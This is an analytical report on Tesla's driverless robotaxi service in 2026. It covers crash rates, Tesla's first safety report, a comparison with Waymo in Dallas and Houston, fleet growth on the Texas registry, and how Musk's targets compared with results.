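At least three of the 24 crashes happened in Dallas or Houston: the collision with a chain in Dallas in May, and the remote operators' crashes in Houston in May and Dallas in August. The two cities had two of the three driverless crashes in May, but only six of the 20 driverless cars that volunteers had found that month. If every car had been equally likely to crash, there would have been about a one in five chance of at least two of the three crashes happening in Dallas and Houston, so the May crashes do not show that the cars drove worse there. Tesla doesn't publish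 mileage by city, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for either one.

The whole driverless fleet had 24 crashes in two million miles, or one per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range of 56,000 to 130,000. That is a lower rate than the early one per 57,000 miles, but the ranges overlap so much that the two rates could be the same. The comparison suggests that removing the monitors did not lead to a large increase in crashes. It is imperfect, because Tesla had months to improve the software and chose when and where to run cars without a monitor.

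Tesla's figures suggest that its driverless cars crashed less often per mile over time, although Motorhead wrote that robotaxi crashes had increased faster than mileage. If the fleet had driven about half a million miles by the end of July, its first nine crashes amount to one per 56,000 miles. The next 15 came in about one and a half million miles, or one per 100,000. The difference could be chance, and late reports could still raise the September count, but there is no sign that the cars were getting worse.

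The crash records do not support the claim, also in Motorhead's headline, that the robotaxis are less safe than human drivers. If 19% to 26% of the 24 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in Jang's data, the robotaxis would have had five or six such crashes in two million miles, or about three per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study was 4.06 per million miles. However, five or six crashes are too few to show that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

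The Cybercab has an even shorter record. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in the two months after paid rides began. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Two others injured someone, but both happened during higher-speed tests with a test driver.

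### Tesla's first safety report

Tesla published its first safety report on the Robotaxi service on October 22, 2026. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short item that a language model wrote for a Chinese news site, gives the main figures. By October 18, the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) in seven cities. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

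The estimate that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is reasonable. The benchmark of 2.78 per million miles also gives about nine, while Waymo's safety data give almost 12. Waymo calculated that over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles.

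If Tesla's cars had injured people at the same rate as human drivers, the chance of seeing none when nine were expected would be about one in 8,000. For airbag deployments, with four expected, it would be about one in 55. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the zeros, but there are doubts about what Tesla counted.

The 3.1 million miles may include some rides with an employee on board, because DoNews lists California among the states, and Tesla still had a driver in every car there. But the total is too small to include all of Tesla's supervised miles. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, quotes Tesla's figure of 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June. At most 380,000 of those were driverless, so an employee was on board for at least two million. If the October total included those two million, only about 1.1 million of its miles could be driverless,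 but the fleet had already driven nearly twice that many driverless miles by the end of September.

Driverless mileage grew fast enough to account for the whole 3.1 million miles. So most likely all or nearly all of them were driverless, and either DoNews was wrong about California or Tesla included a small number of supervised miles from there.

The other, more serious doubt concerns a driverless crash that Motorhead found, which happened in August or September and after which someone needed hospital treatment. Tesla's report covers both months, so its count of zero injuries cannot be right if it should include that crash.

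The crash may have happened during testing rather than in the taxi service. According to Webtekno, the Cybercab's two injury crashes happened with a test driver on board. They do not seem to be among the 19 crashes Motorhead lists with a safety monitor, because the only two injury crashes in that group match the ones from July 2025. Motorhead may have left out the Cybercab tests, or it may have counted at least one of the two crashes as driverless. If it counted a test crash as driverless, Tesla could correctly exclude that crash from a report on its taxi service.

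Tesla may instead have used a narrower definition of injury than NHTSA, which requires companies to report injuries that are only alleged, as well as injuries to people in the other vehicle. A misclassified test seems more likely, because Tesla filed the hospital report itself and must have known that people would compare it with the claim of zero. But this is a guess, which Tesla could confirm or refute by publishing the list of crashes it considered.

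The disputed crash matters more for Tesla's credibility than for the statistics. If Tesla had one injury crash where human drivers would have had nine, the chance of doing that well by luck would still be only about one in 800.

Tesla's cars had another advantage, though, unrelated to how they drive. A robotaxi often travels empty, while a human-driven car always carries at least one person who can get hurt. In Jang's sample of driverless crashes, mostly Waymo's, about half of the cars were unoccupied. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and 44% of those with passengers. This benefits the public, but it means that a low injury rate partly reflects empty cars. Tesla's cars also avoided freeways, and the company can stop the service in bad weather.

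### Why a few million miles say nothing about deaths

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.04 deaths over 3.1 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 96% chance of covering that distance without a death.

Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. This estimate uses the rule of three, a common shortcut: if an event has not happened in a given number of miles, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than three divided by that number. At the pace of October and November, about 153,000 miles a day, driving that far would take four and a half years. A single death would increase the distance needed to almost 400 million miles.

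A larger fleet could cover the distance sooner. But Tesla will keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. An update could introduce a rare, deadly fault that earlier miles could not reveal.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they can be used to compare Tesla with human drivers sooner. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its cities have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. At that rate, they would average fewer than one such crash in 3.1 million miles, and about half the time they would have none. By the rule of three, Tesla would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. It could reach that distance within weeks if the 10 million miles it announced in December were all driverless.

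Even Waymo, which has driven more than 270 million miles, combines deaths and serious injuries in one figure. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

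## How did Tesla's service compare with Waymo's?

In April 2026, Waymo's service was much larger than Tesla's in Austin and larger in Dallas. In Houston, each company covered an area equal to less than 4% of the city, Waymo in the center and Tesla in the suburbs, though Waymo almost certainly had more cars. Waymo maps a city and tests its cars there for months before carrying the public. Tesla also opened in small zones, with very few cars, although it says its software works anywhere.

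### Waymo's arrival in Texas

Waymo first carried public riders in Austin in October 2024, when it offered free trips to people on its waiting list, according to Google's *Austin, get ready for your first fully autonomous ride!* (2024). The full launch followed on March 4, 2025 (Liedtke, *Uber and Waymo launch driverless ride service in Austin*, 2025), less than four months before Tesla opened there. Austin customers book Waymo's cars through the Uber app. They can't specifically request a Waymo, but they can change a setting to improve their chances of getting one.

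Waymo began preparing in Houston in late May 2025, when trained staff started driving about ten cars manually to gather data on the streets, according to Axios' *Waymo begins testing robotaxis in Houston* (2025). It began testing in Dallas that summer. On February 24, 2026, Waymo invited its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). Before Waymo, Cruise had briefly offered robotaxi rides in Houston, until its owner, General Motors, shut the service down.

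Riders in Dallas and Houston use Waymo's own app, and at first they needed an invitation. Waymo opened the Dallas service to everyone on August 4, after nearly 150,000 people had ridden there, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It did the same in Houston on August 20, after more than 100,000 people had ridden there, according to a second *From the road* post (2026).

Tesla runs its own fleet, while Waymo has the car-rental company Avis Budget Group maintain its Dallas cars, get them ready and handle depot work, under an agreement that Waymo (2025) announced seven months before the launch.

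### April 2026, city by city

The table compares the two services around the time of Tesla's launch in Dallas and Houston.

| City | Company | Service area (square miles) | Cars | Employee in the car | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Tesla | 244 | 46 on Robotaxi Tracker, about a dozen of them driverless | In most cars | Robotaxi app |
| Austin | Waymo | about 140 | more than 250, according to city officials | No | Uber app |
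| Dallas | Tesla | 31 | 1 on the tracker at launch | No | Robotaxi app |
| Dallas | Waymo | 48 | 16 on the tracker | No | Waymo app, by invitation |
| Houston | Tesla | 25 | 1 on the tracker at launch, 2 days later | Probably not | Robotaxi app |
| Houston | Waymo | 23 | 1 on the tracker, "dozens" according to Waymo | No | Waymo app, by invitation |

Operating hours are harder to compare. Tesla's cars seem to stop at night, since the app showed Chris Ramos a message late in the evening about remaining service time. KPRC's *Waymo launches public self-driving rides in Houston* (2026) reports that riders can reach a support agent at any hour, which suggests that Waymo's cars run all night.

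Dnistran concluded from the tracker's figures for both companies that Waymo's presence in Dallas and Houston was "not much bigger than Tesla's". That is fair for the size of the Houston zones, but the tracker's count of one Waymo there cannot be right. A Waymo spokesperson said in February that the first Houston fleet had "dozens" of Jaguar SUVs, according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026), and KPRC filmed several of them queuing at a railroad crossing.

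Waymo also had too many riders in Houston to have been using a single car. Waymo told Axios that tens of thousands of people were using the service by May 13 (*Waymo nearly doubles Houston service area before World Cup*, 2026). One car running day and night from February 24 to that date would have completed fewer than 4,700 rides at two and a half rides an hour, the limit in the simplified example of a one-car service.

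The tracker's volunteers found most of Tesla's Texas fleet but evidently missed most of Waymo's Houston cars, perhaps because they were more interested in Tesla. The tracker's numbers for the two companies are therefore not comparable, and its count of 16 Waymos in Dallas may also be too low. The Texas registry listed 577 Waymos in late May. Waymo had put its Austin fleet at 300, according to The Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026). That leaves about 277 for Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, though some may not have been carrying passengers.

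Tesla's and Waymo's service areas in Houston did not overlap. Waymo served part of the area inside the I-610 loop, including downtown, Midtown and Montrose, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026). Tesla served suburbs to the northwest.

Some people in Dallas could use either service. Both zones included at least part of downtown and reached north to Northwest Highway. Waymo's also extended south to the Bishop Arts District and parts of South Dallas, according to Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in Dallas*. Even with only 16 cars, Waymo had one for every three square miles, compared with one for every 31 at Tesla's launch.

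Tesla's service was easier to join, though. Axios noted that anyone inside the zone with the Robotaxi app could request a ride. Both companies had more potential customers than their cars could carry. Waymo limited who could request a ride, so a Dallas resident without an invitation could not use Waymo in April but might get a Tesla after waiting an hour or two.

### Two ways to enter a city

Waymo first makes a detailed map of the streets and has employees drive there. It then compares the software's performance with an established baseline, looks for unusual local features and adjusts the software where necessary, according to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). Next, the cars drive with nobody at the wheel. In newer cities, these driverless rides are for employees first, according to a July post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo then opens them to invited riders, and finally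 to everyone else.

Musk has criticized this approach as slow and said Tesla's technology "works anywhere", according to Reuters. In April 2025, Fortune reported, he told investors that once the service worked in a few American cities, Tesla could extend it nationwide. If he is right, Tesla can enter a new city without paying to map it and update the map.

But mapping is only part of the cost of entering a city. Gil (2026) reports in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* that Uber's planned robotaxi depot in Houston will have 50,000 square feet of space, 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays. A large Tesla fleet also needs somewhere to charge, clean and repair its cars. And a company pays for its first map of a city only once, so the map's cost per ride falls as the fleet grows. Tesla's cheaper cars are probably a bigger advantage, because it saves money on every car it adds.

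Waymo took nine months to go from its first manual drives in Houston to its first invited riders, and another six to open to everyone. But it can prepare several cities at once. In the ten months between Tesla's launch in Austin and its expansion to Dallas and Houston, Waymo opened in both of those cities and in San Antonio and Orlando.

Tesla's pace of expansion looks better when the companies are compared at the same stage. Waymo opened its taxi service around Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers behind the wheel, and offered driverless rides to the general public there only in October 2020. Waymo's full launch in Austin came more than four years after that. Tesla went from one Texas city to three in ten months. It has also added cities faster since then, going from three in April to seven by mid-October, while Waymo went from 11 in May to 13 in November. But a city with two cars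 counts the same as one with 250 in these totals.

Tesla was also more cautious than "works anywhere" suggests. On the April 22 earnings call, Musk told investors that Dallas and Houston had the same software as the Bay Area and that expansion was limited by "really rigorous validation", according to a transcript on the investor site Equibles. Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* (2026) reports that he called this a "cautious approach" to avoid injuries and deaths.

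The two statements can both be true if the software can drive almost anywhere with a person ready to correct it, as FSD does in owners' cars, but still makes dangerous mistakes too often to drive alone. Tesla would then need to check how often those mistakes happen, but it would not need to study each city. This would explain the small fleets. It doesn't explain as well why Tesla chose quiet districts outside the centers of Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando, as CTV News reported in July. That choice suggests Tesla expected its software to do worse on busier streets.

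Dallas was an exception, because Tesla's zone there included at least part of downtown. But Tesla's support agent indicated to Reuters' reporter that the company did not allow its cars on the streets around City Hall. If so, Tesla was also deciding street by street where its cars could go, as Waymo does.

Waymo claims that its technology is "generalizable" and that it has fewer local problems to solve in each new city. It opened service in four cities on one day, which supports that claim. The practical difference between the companies is therefore smaller than Musk's criticism implies. Both limit where their cars go and expand as they gain confidence, but Waymo does more of the checking before the public can ride.

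It isn't clear whether Waymo's months of local testing make its service safer than Tesla's. That testing should reveal difficult places before passengers reach them, such as the Dallas intersection where Reuters' Tesla missed the same left turn four times. But nobody has reported how a Waymo handles that turn, and the Tesla's mistake delayed its passenger without hurting anyone. Crash records don't settle the question either, because Tesla doesn't publish its mileage by city.

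### Waymo's growth and its troubles

In February 2026, before it opened in Dallas and Houston, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). By early May it was giving more than 500,000. Fortune still put the number at more than 500,000 in November, although Waymo's co-chief executive had predicted over a million a week by the end of the year.

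In May, Waymo announced that it would enlarge its Houston zone to 50 square miles, adding the Texas Medical Center and the stadium that hosted World Cup matches. On December 2 it began letting teenagers as young as 13 ride there without an adult, according to *Waymo launches driverless rides for teens in Houston* (Barbee, 2026). Tesla's Houston zone has covered roughly 254 square miles since October, about five times the area Waymo announced. By November Tesla also had more cars than Waymo on the Texas registry. But Ethan McKanna's experience in Houston showed that a large zone can be of little help to someone trying to get a ride.

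Waymo's larger service has also had more serious trouble with regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, opened an investigation after several Waymo cars in Austin drove past school buses that had their stop arms out. Waymo's chief safety officer told Congress in February that software changes had already improved the cars' performance.

That month a Waymo spokesperson also told KPRC, "We understand Texas weather," and said that radar and lidar could often "see through the weather." In April, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio during heavy rain and was swept into a waterway. Waymo paused its service in the city and recalled its US fleet over a software problem, though its cars kept running elsewhere. The sensors may often work through rain, but a car also has to recognize when the water on a road is too deep to cross.

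Waymo suspended all driverless taxi rides on freeways in November after California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Similar incidents had happened in May. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the ban on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the November construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries.

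Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere else the same day. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, including Austin but not Dallas or Houston, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The suspension therefore did not immediately affect riders in Dallas or Houston. But Waymo had announced in August that it would soon test driverless cars on Dallas freeways, the last step before offering those routes to the public. After the suspension, it said it was continuing freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel, so driverless freeway rides in Dallas will probably come later than planned.

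Reuters' reporter had a slow ride because his Tesla avoided the freeway to downtown Dallas. That complaint is less damaging to Tesla because a Waymo would have avoided the freeway too.

Floods, school-bus stop arms, construction zones and police blocking a freeway are all temporary, so a map made months earlier won't include them. Waymo's preparation is better suited to permanent features, such as an odd intersection. Musk could reasonably cite Waymo's failures in these situations as evidence that a robotaxi needs good general judgment more than a good map. But they don't show that Tesla's cars have better judgment, because Tesla has had far fewer chances to fail.

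Tesla's driverless cars gave perhaps 3,300 rides a week in the first half of 2026, a rough estimate based on their mileage, compared with Waymo's 500,000. At these rates, a problem that occurs once in a million rides would happen every two weeks at Waymo and about once in six years at Tesla.

### Avride, Uber and the next entrants

A third company, Avride, began taking public riders in Dallas before either Waymo or Tesla. It started in December 2025, offering rides through the Uber app in nine square miles around downtown, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Waymo and Tesla were ahead of Avride in removing the employee. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes by Avride's cars in Texas. Avride had 317 cars on the state registry that month, more than seven times as many as Tesla, which is another reason not to treat the registry as a ranking of driverless services. Lyft,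 Uber's main American rival, also announced plans for a Dallas robotaxi service, to start as soon as 2026.

Gil reported that Uber plans to start a service in Houston by mid-2027 with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. It will use Lucid's Gravity SUV with cameras, lidar and radar. Axios reported that people had seen the partners' test vehicles inside the I-610 loop in April 2026, so the service's first zone may compete with Waymo's in the center of the city. By June the partners had nearly 100 engineering vehicles in California and Texas.

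Uber can start a robotaxi service with few cars more easily than Tesla can, because its app can offer customers a human driver when no robotaxi is nearby. When Reuters' reporter in Houston could not find a second Tesla, she had to book a ride through Uber's app instead.

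## How did the service grow after the launch, and did it meet Tesla's targets?

Dallas and Houston had only a handful of Tesla robotaxis each until at least mid-June. The service grew much faster in the second half of 2026. By early December, Tesla was running driverless taxis in eight metropolitan areas and had almost 2,000 cars on the Texas registry. Probably no more than about half of those cars were carrying passengers. Tesla missed most of the targets Musk had set, some by a very wide margin.

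### Dallas and Houston after launch week

Nearly all the published counts for the two cities come from Robotaxi Tracker's volunteers. By mid-May they had found five driverless Teslas in Dallas and six in Houston, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing*. EVXL found only three in each city listed on Robotaxi Tracker's site for the seven days to May 26.

| Period in 2026 | Dallas | Houston | Reported by |
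|---|---|---|---|
| Launch weekend | 1 | 1 | TechCrunch |
| Mid-May | 5 | 6 | CleanTechnica |
| Week to May 26 | 3 | 3 | EVXL |
| One week in mid-June | 7 | 3 | Electrek |
| October 26 | no count | 34 | Lambert |

EVXL concluded that the fleet was shrinking, since the total for all three Texas cities fell from 39 driverless cars to 20 within two weeks. Most of that drop probably isn't real, because the 39 probably covers a longer period than the 20, and Dnistran found 39 again at the end of May. The tracker's weekly counts, which are fairer to compare, were 20 driverless Teslas in the week ending May 26 and 14 in a week in mid-June. That suggests a smaller but real decline, unless fewer riders were sending in photographs.

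The June count is also the only evidence that any car in Dallas or Houston ever carried a safety monitor. Electrek listed 26 active cars in Texas, 14 of them driverless, which leaves 12 with a monitor. If all 12 were in Austin, only four of the 16 cars there would have been driverless, down from 14 three weeks earlier. That would be surprising, because Tesla had said in May that it was increasing the number of driverless cars in Austin. Some of the cars new to Dallas may have started out with a monitor, or the volunteers may have listed them as monitored until a rider reported an empty front seat. No published account from either city describes an employee in the car, and IT之家 reports that the Houston service has had no monitors since April. Monitored rides in the two cities were therefore probably rare, if there were any.

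Tesla enlarged its Dallas zone in late August. *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Musk reposted a comparison of the old and new maps that showed a 158% increase. If the old zone was the 31 square miles Tesla launched with, the new one covered about 80 square miles. IT之家 still gave the area as 31 square miles in late October, probably using the launch figure. By late November the zone covered about 150 square miles, so Tesla must have enlarged it at least twice.

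In Houston, Tesla kept the original zone until October 26 and then made it ten times larger. The new zone is shaped like a rocket, and Lambert called it "a service area drawn for a meme". About 1.2 million people live in the new zone, which includes most of Waymo's zone but neither of the city's two main airports.

Tesla began running driverless cars 24 hours a day in all eight areas around November 12. It made the change in Dallas on November 11, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). A video from the following weekend showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot and more arriving on a truck. Customers there could start booking them on November 19.

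Unlike Tesla's earlier announcements, its October safety report gave driverless mileage by city. By October 18, the cars had driven 608,130 miles in Dallas and nearly 226,000 in Houston, or about 3,300 and 1,200 miles a day since the launch. If a robotaxi gives two 4.5-mile rides an hour and drives 3.3 miles to reach each customer, it covers 150 miles in about ten hours. If that is a typical day's work, the Dallas mileage would take 22 cars working every day for six months, and the Houston mileage would take eight. Volunteers had found at most seven cars in Dallas in a week in June, so the fleet there must have grown well beyond 22 by October.

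### From three cities to eight

Tesla's first driverless service outside Texas opened in Miami on July 3. Orlando and Tampa followed on July 21. Tesla still started with a small zone in each Florida city, covering between 24 and 59 square miles.

By August 20, Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*. That was almost 14 months after the Austin service opened and four months after Tesla launched in Dallas and Houston with no one in the front seats.

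On September 3, Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs into paid service in Austin. *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reported that volunteers had by then found more than 200 driverless Teslas in six cities, compared with more than 4,000 Waymos in 14. Tesla's fleet was still about a twentieth the size of Waymo's, but it had grown more than tenfold since mid-June.

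Tesla opened the service in Fort Worth on November 2 with Model Ys and a zone of roughly 145 square miles, which included all or part of six neighboring towns, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026). San Antonio followed a week later, less than two weeks after Tesla hinted at the launch (CultureMap San Antonio, *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio*, 2026). Its zone covered about 274 square miles, 11 times the size of Tesla's original Houston zone.

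The larger opening zones suggest that Tesla had become more confident in the software, but they are weak evidence of better service because Tesla can enlarge a map without changing anything else.

### Passing Waymo on the Texas registry

Waymo had more than 13 times as many cars as Tesla on the first Texas list in May (The Star's *Tesla reveals its Texas robotaxi fleet is dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026)). Tesla took the lead less than six months later.

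| Date in 2026 | All Teslas | Cybercabs | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 42 | – | 577 |
| Early September | about 420 | 45 | – |
| October 21 | 811 | 449 | – |
| November 10 | 1,302 | 573 | 1,297 |
| November 17 | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 |
| December 4 | 1,958 | 1,224 | – |

Waymo soon regained the lead and was 15 cars ahead on November 17. That day, Tesla added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y in a single batch. Nine days later, it added 285 more Cybercabs.

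Tesla moved ahead on November 10 mostly by adding Model Ys. Their number had doubled in under three weeks, from 362 to 729, while the number of Cybercabs had not changed since the end of October. Between November 17 and December 4, Tesla added about 450 Cybercabs, and the number of Model Ys stayed at 734.

### How many cars were carrying passengers?

The registry gives only an upper limit on the number of cars in service. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged 518, or 47%, of the 1,107 Cybercabs that Tesla had registered by late November. The same share of all 1,958 Teslas on the December 4 list would be about 920 cars.

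This estimate could be too high or too low. Riders had only three days to find the 285 cars that Tesla registered on November 26, so a larger share of the older cars may have been in service. But someone may have logged a Cybercab in September that Tesla has since taken off the road, and the share may differ for Model Ys.

The number of cars can be checked against Tesla's announced mileage totals, which imply about 153,000 miles a day between October 18 and December 2 if all 10 million miles were driverless. At 150 miles a day per car, that is about 1,020 cars in all eight areas. If two or three million of the miles were supervised, the estimate falls to between 580 and 730 cars.

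The two methods together suggest that roughly 600 to 1,000 driverless Teslas were carrying passengers in late November, most of them in Texas. The mileage figure is an average over six weeks, so the number at the end of that period was probably higher.

In May, when the weekly count was 20, EVXL predicted that Tesla would not have 1,000 driverless cars in service in Texas by year-end, because that would require a fiftyfold increase. The bank Morgan Stanley had forecast 1,000 Tesla robotaxis by the end of the year. By late November, the count had probably grown at least thirtyfold. Morgan Stanley's forecast therefore looks close, but EVXL could still be right because its prediction excluded the cars in Florida.

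### The April earnings call

Musk told investors on April 22, four days after the Dallas and Houston launch, that robotaxis would not bring in significant revenue in 2026, and he defended his "cautious approach." Several analysts said afterward that the expansion was slower than they had expected, Reuters reported.

Investors had reason to be disappointed. Nine months earlier, Musk had predicted that Tesla's robotaxis would serve half the US population by the end of 2025. Now they learned that two large cities had received a few cars between them and that the service would not earn much that year. But slow growth was sensible if the software still had problems, because a serious injury in one of the first driverless cars could have delayed Tesla far longer than a few months of testing.

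On the October earnings call, Elluswamy said Cybercab service would start in Dallas the following month, which it did. He also said owners could begin adding their own cars to the robotaxi fleet as early as the second quarter of 2027.

### Why robotaxis matter so much to the share price

Reuters put Tesla's market value at $1.6 trillion in May, more than five times that of any other carmaker. This put Tesla roughly $1.3 trillion ahead of the second most valuable carmaker. Tesla's car sales were in a slump, and that gap, about 80% of its value, depended largely on businesses that barely existed yet, chiefly robotaxis and robots.

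Tesla could earn fares from a robotaxi for years, with no driver to pay, instead of profiting once from selling the car. Musk also hopes to turn cars that Tesla has already sold into taxis through a software update, which would let the fleet grow without Tesla building or buying more cars.

Delays are expensive for a company valued on its future profits, because investors pay less for profits that arrive later. If robotaxis account for $800 billion of Tesla's value and investors discount future profits by 10% a year, delaying all robotaxi profits by a year would reduce Tesla's value by about $73 billion. Both inputs are assumptions, but the example shows why investors care about a launch that brings in almost no money.

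Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on September 3, the day the Cybercab entered service. 24/7 Wall St. had valued the company at $1.3 trillion in mid-August, so the rise added roughly $65 billion, or over $1 billion for each of the 45 Cybercabs then on the Texas registry. Those cars could never earn that much in fares, so investors were betting that many more would follow.

Other changes in Tesla's share price are harder to attribute to robotaxis. The shares fell 14% on July 23, the day after the company's second-quarter earnings call, but other technology companies' shares fell too, including those of Waymo's parent, Alphabet, which dropped 7%.

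Demand for driverless rides is also uncertain. San Angelo LIVE! cites a Pew Research Center survey in which seven in ten American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car. The remaining three in ten could easily keep 1,000 cars busy, but a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would probably need some of the others as customers too.

### Targets and results

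Musk predicted a large robotaxi fleet for years before Tesla carried its first passenger. The table compares the main targets for the service with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Target set | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None until June 2025 |
| 2025 | 1,000 cars within a month of the service's debut | 42 on the Texas registry after 11 months |
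| 2025 | 500 cars in Austin and more than 1,000 in the Bay Area by the end of the year | About 42 and 130, nearly all with an employee aboard |
| July 2025 | Half the US population served by the end of the year | Service only in Austin and the Bay Area, home to about 3% of Americans |
| July 2025 | Owners' cars joining the fleet in 2026 | Postponed to the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| January 2026 | Seven new cities in the first half of the year | Dallas and Houston opened in time, three others opened in July, and two had not opened |
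| January 2026 | Cybercab production starting in April | Met, but production was slow at first |
| January 2026 | Dozens of major cities by the end of the year | Eight metropolitan areas without an employee aboard |
| October 2026 | Cybercab rides in Dallas in November | Met on November 19 |

The seven cities planned for the first half of 2026 were Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando, Tampa, Phoenix and Las Vegas. Miami missed the deadline by three days, and Orlando and Tampa missed it by three weeks. Those delays were minor compared with the ones in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which were more than five months late by early December.

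Electrek (2026) reported 42 cars in Austin and 130 in the Bay Area. In January, Musk had given a figure of 500 for the two areas combined, which is almost three times Electrek's total but only a third of the 1,500 he had promised. He had also quietly reduced the Austin target from 500 to about 60.

Musk's forecast about half the population was "subject to regulatory approvals". Regulation was an obstacle in California, but Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017. Even so, at the end of 2025 Tesla's service there covered only one metropolitan area, and every car carrying customers had a monitor in it.

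Tesla met the targets that were a few months away and mostly missed the more ambitious ones. The November launch in Dallas is weak evidence that owners' cars will join the fleet on time, because a company knows more about next month than next year. Musk said in July 2025 that this would "confidently" happen in 2026, so the date has already slipped. Owners' cars may also be harder to support remotely, since they reportedly lack the robotaxis' second communications unit. However, Tesla now has a sizable driverless fleet, which it lacked when it made the earlier forecasts.

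### Why the service grew slowly and then quickly

Musk blamed the slow start on safety validation, which means checking that the software is safe enough before adding more cars. A reader quoted by CleanTechnica gave a more specific version of what Musk had told investors in April, saying the main problem was cars getting in other drivers' way or driving in loops when they should have given up, rather than crashes. This account is secondhand, but riders in Dallas also described cars driving in loops. Tesla can send help to a handful of stuck cars, but a thousand of them would be a serious nuisance to a city.

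Validation does not fully explain the later growth. In June, Electrek reported that Musk was waiting for version 15 of FSD before expanding aggressively. EVXL described version 15 as a complete redesign with about ten times as many parameters, due in late 2026 or early 2027. But Tesla's list in Texas had already grown tenfold by early September. Either updates to the existing software had fixed enough of the problems, or Tesla had decided to tolerate more of them. There is some evidence for both. Reported crashes per mile did not increase as the fleet grew, but riders were still complaining of loops and missed drop-offs in August.

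Remote staffing may also have held Tesla back, but Tesla has not disclosed how many cars each employee watches. A staff shortage doesn't explain well why a city had only three cars, because a few people could watch those one-to-one. Staffing is a more serious limit with hundreds of cars, especially now that they run all night. Waymo had one assistant on duty for every 40 or more cars. If Tesla needed one for every five, a fleet of 1,000 would require 200 on duty at any time, or about 840 employees working 40-hour weeks. Tesla's growth suggests that it has hired many more people or needs far fewer per car than it did in January, when employees were following the first driverless cars around Austin.

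Regulation explains where Tesla expanded better than it explains when. Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to fewer regulatory obstacles there. But Tesla expanded faster in autumn than in spring, even though Texas law had, if anything, become slightly stricter by requiring state authorization. In Nevada, Tesla received approval in August but still had not opened in Las Vegas by early December, so it was waiting for more than permission.

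A shortage of cars cannot explain the slow start either. Tesla was already mass-producing the Model Y, and it had about 375 of them on the Texas registry before the Cybercab carried its first paying customer. Production matters much more to the growth since then. Between September 3 and December 4, Tesla added 1,179 Cybercabs to the registry, or about 13 a day. Tesla can sell a Model Y to any driver, but it has only begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab, so for now the obvious use for one is in its own fleet. Some of the autumn growth on the registry may therefore reflect how many Cybercabs the factory had built rather than how many the service was ready to use.

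Most likely, unreliable software kept the fleet small until the summer, and Cybercab production then made the registry grow faster than the service. Tesla plans to end production of its Cybertruck pickup in Austin by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab. It also plans to spend €3 billion on expanding its Berlin plant, partly for a factory that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Musk has said he eventually wants two million Cybercabs in the United States, about a thousand times the number of cars Tesla had on the Texas registry in December.
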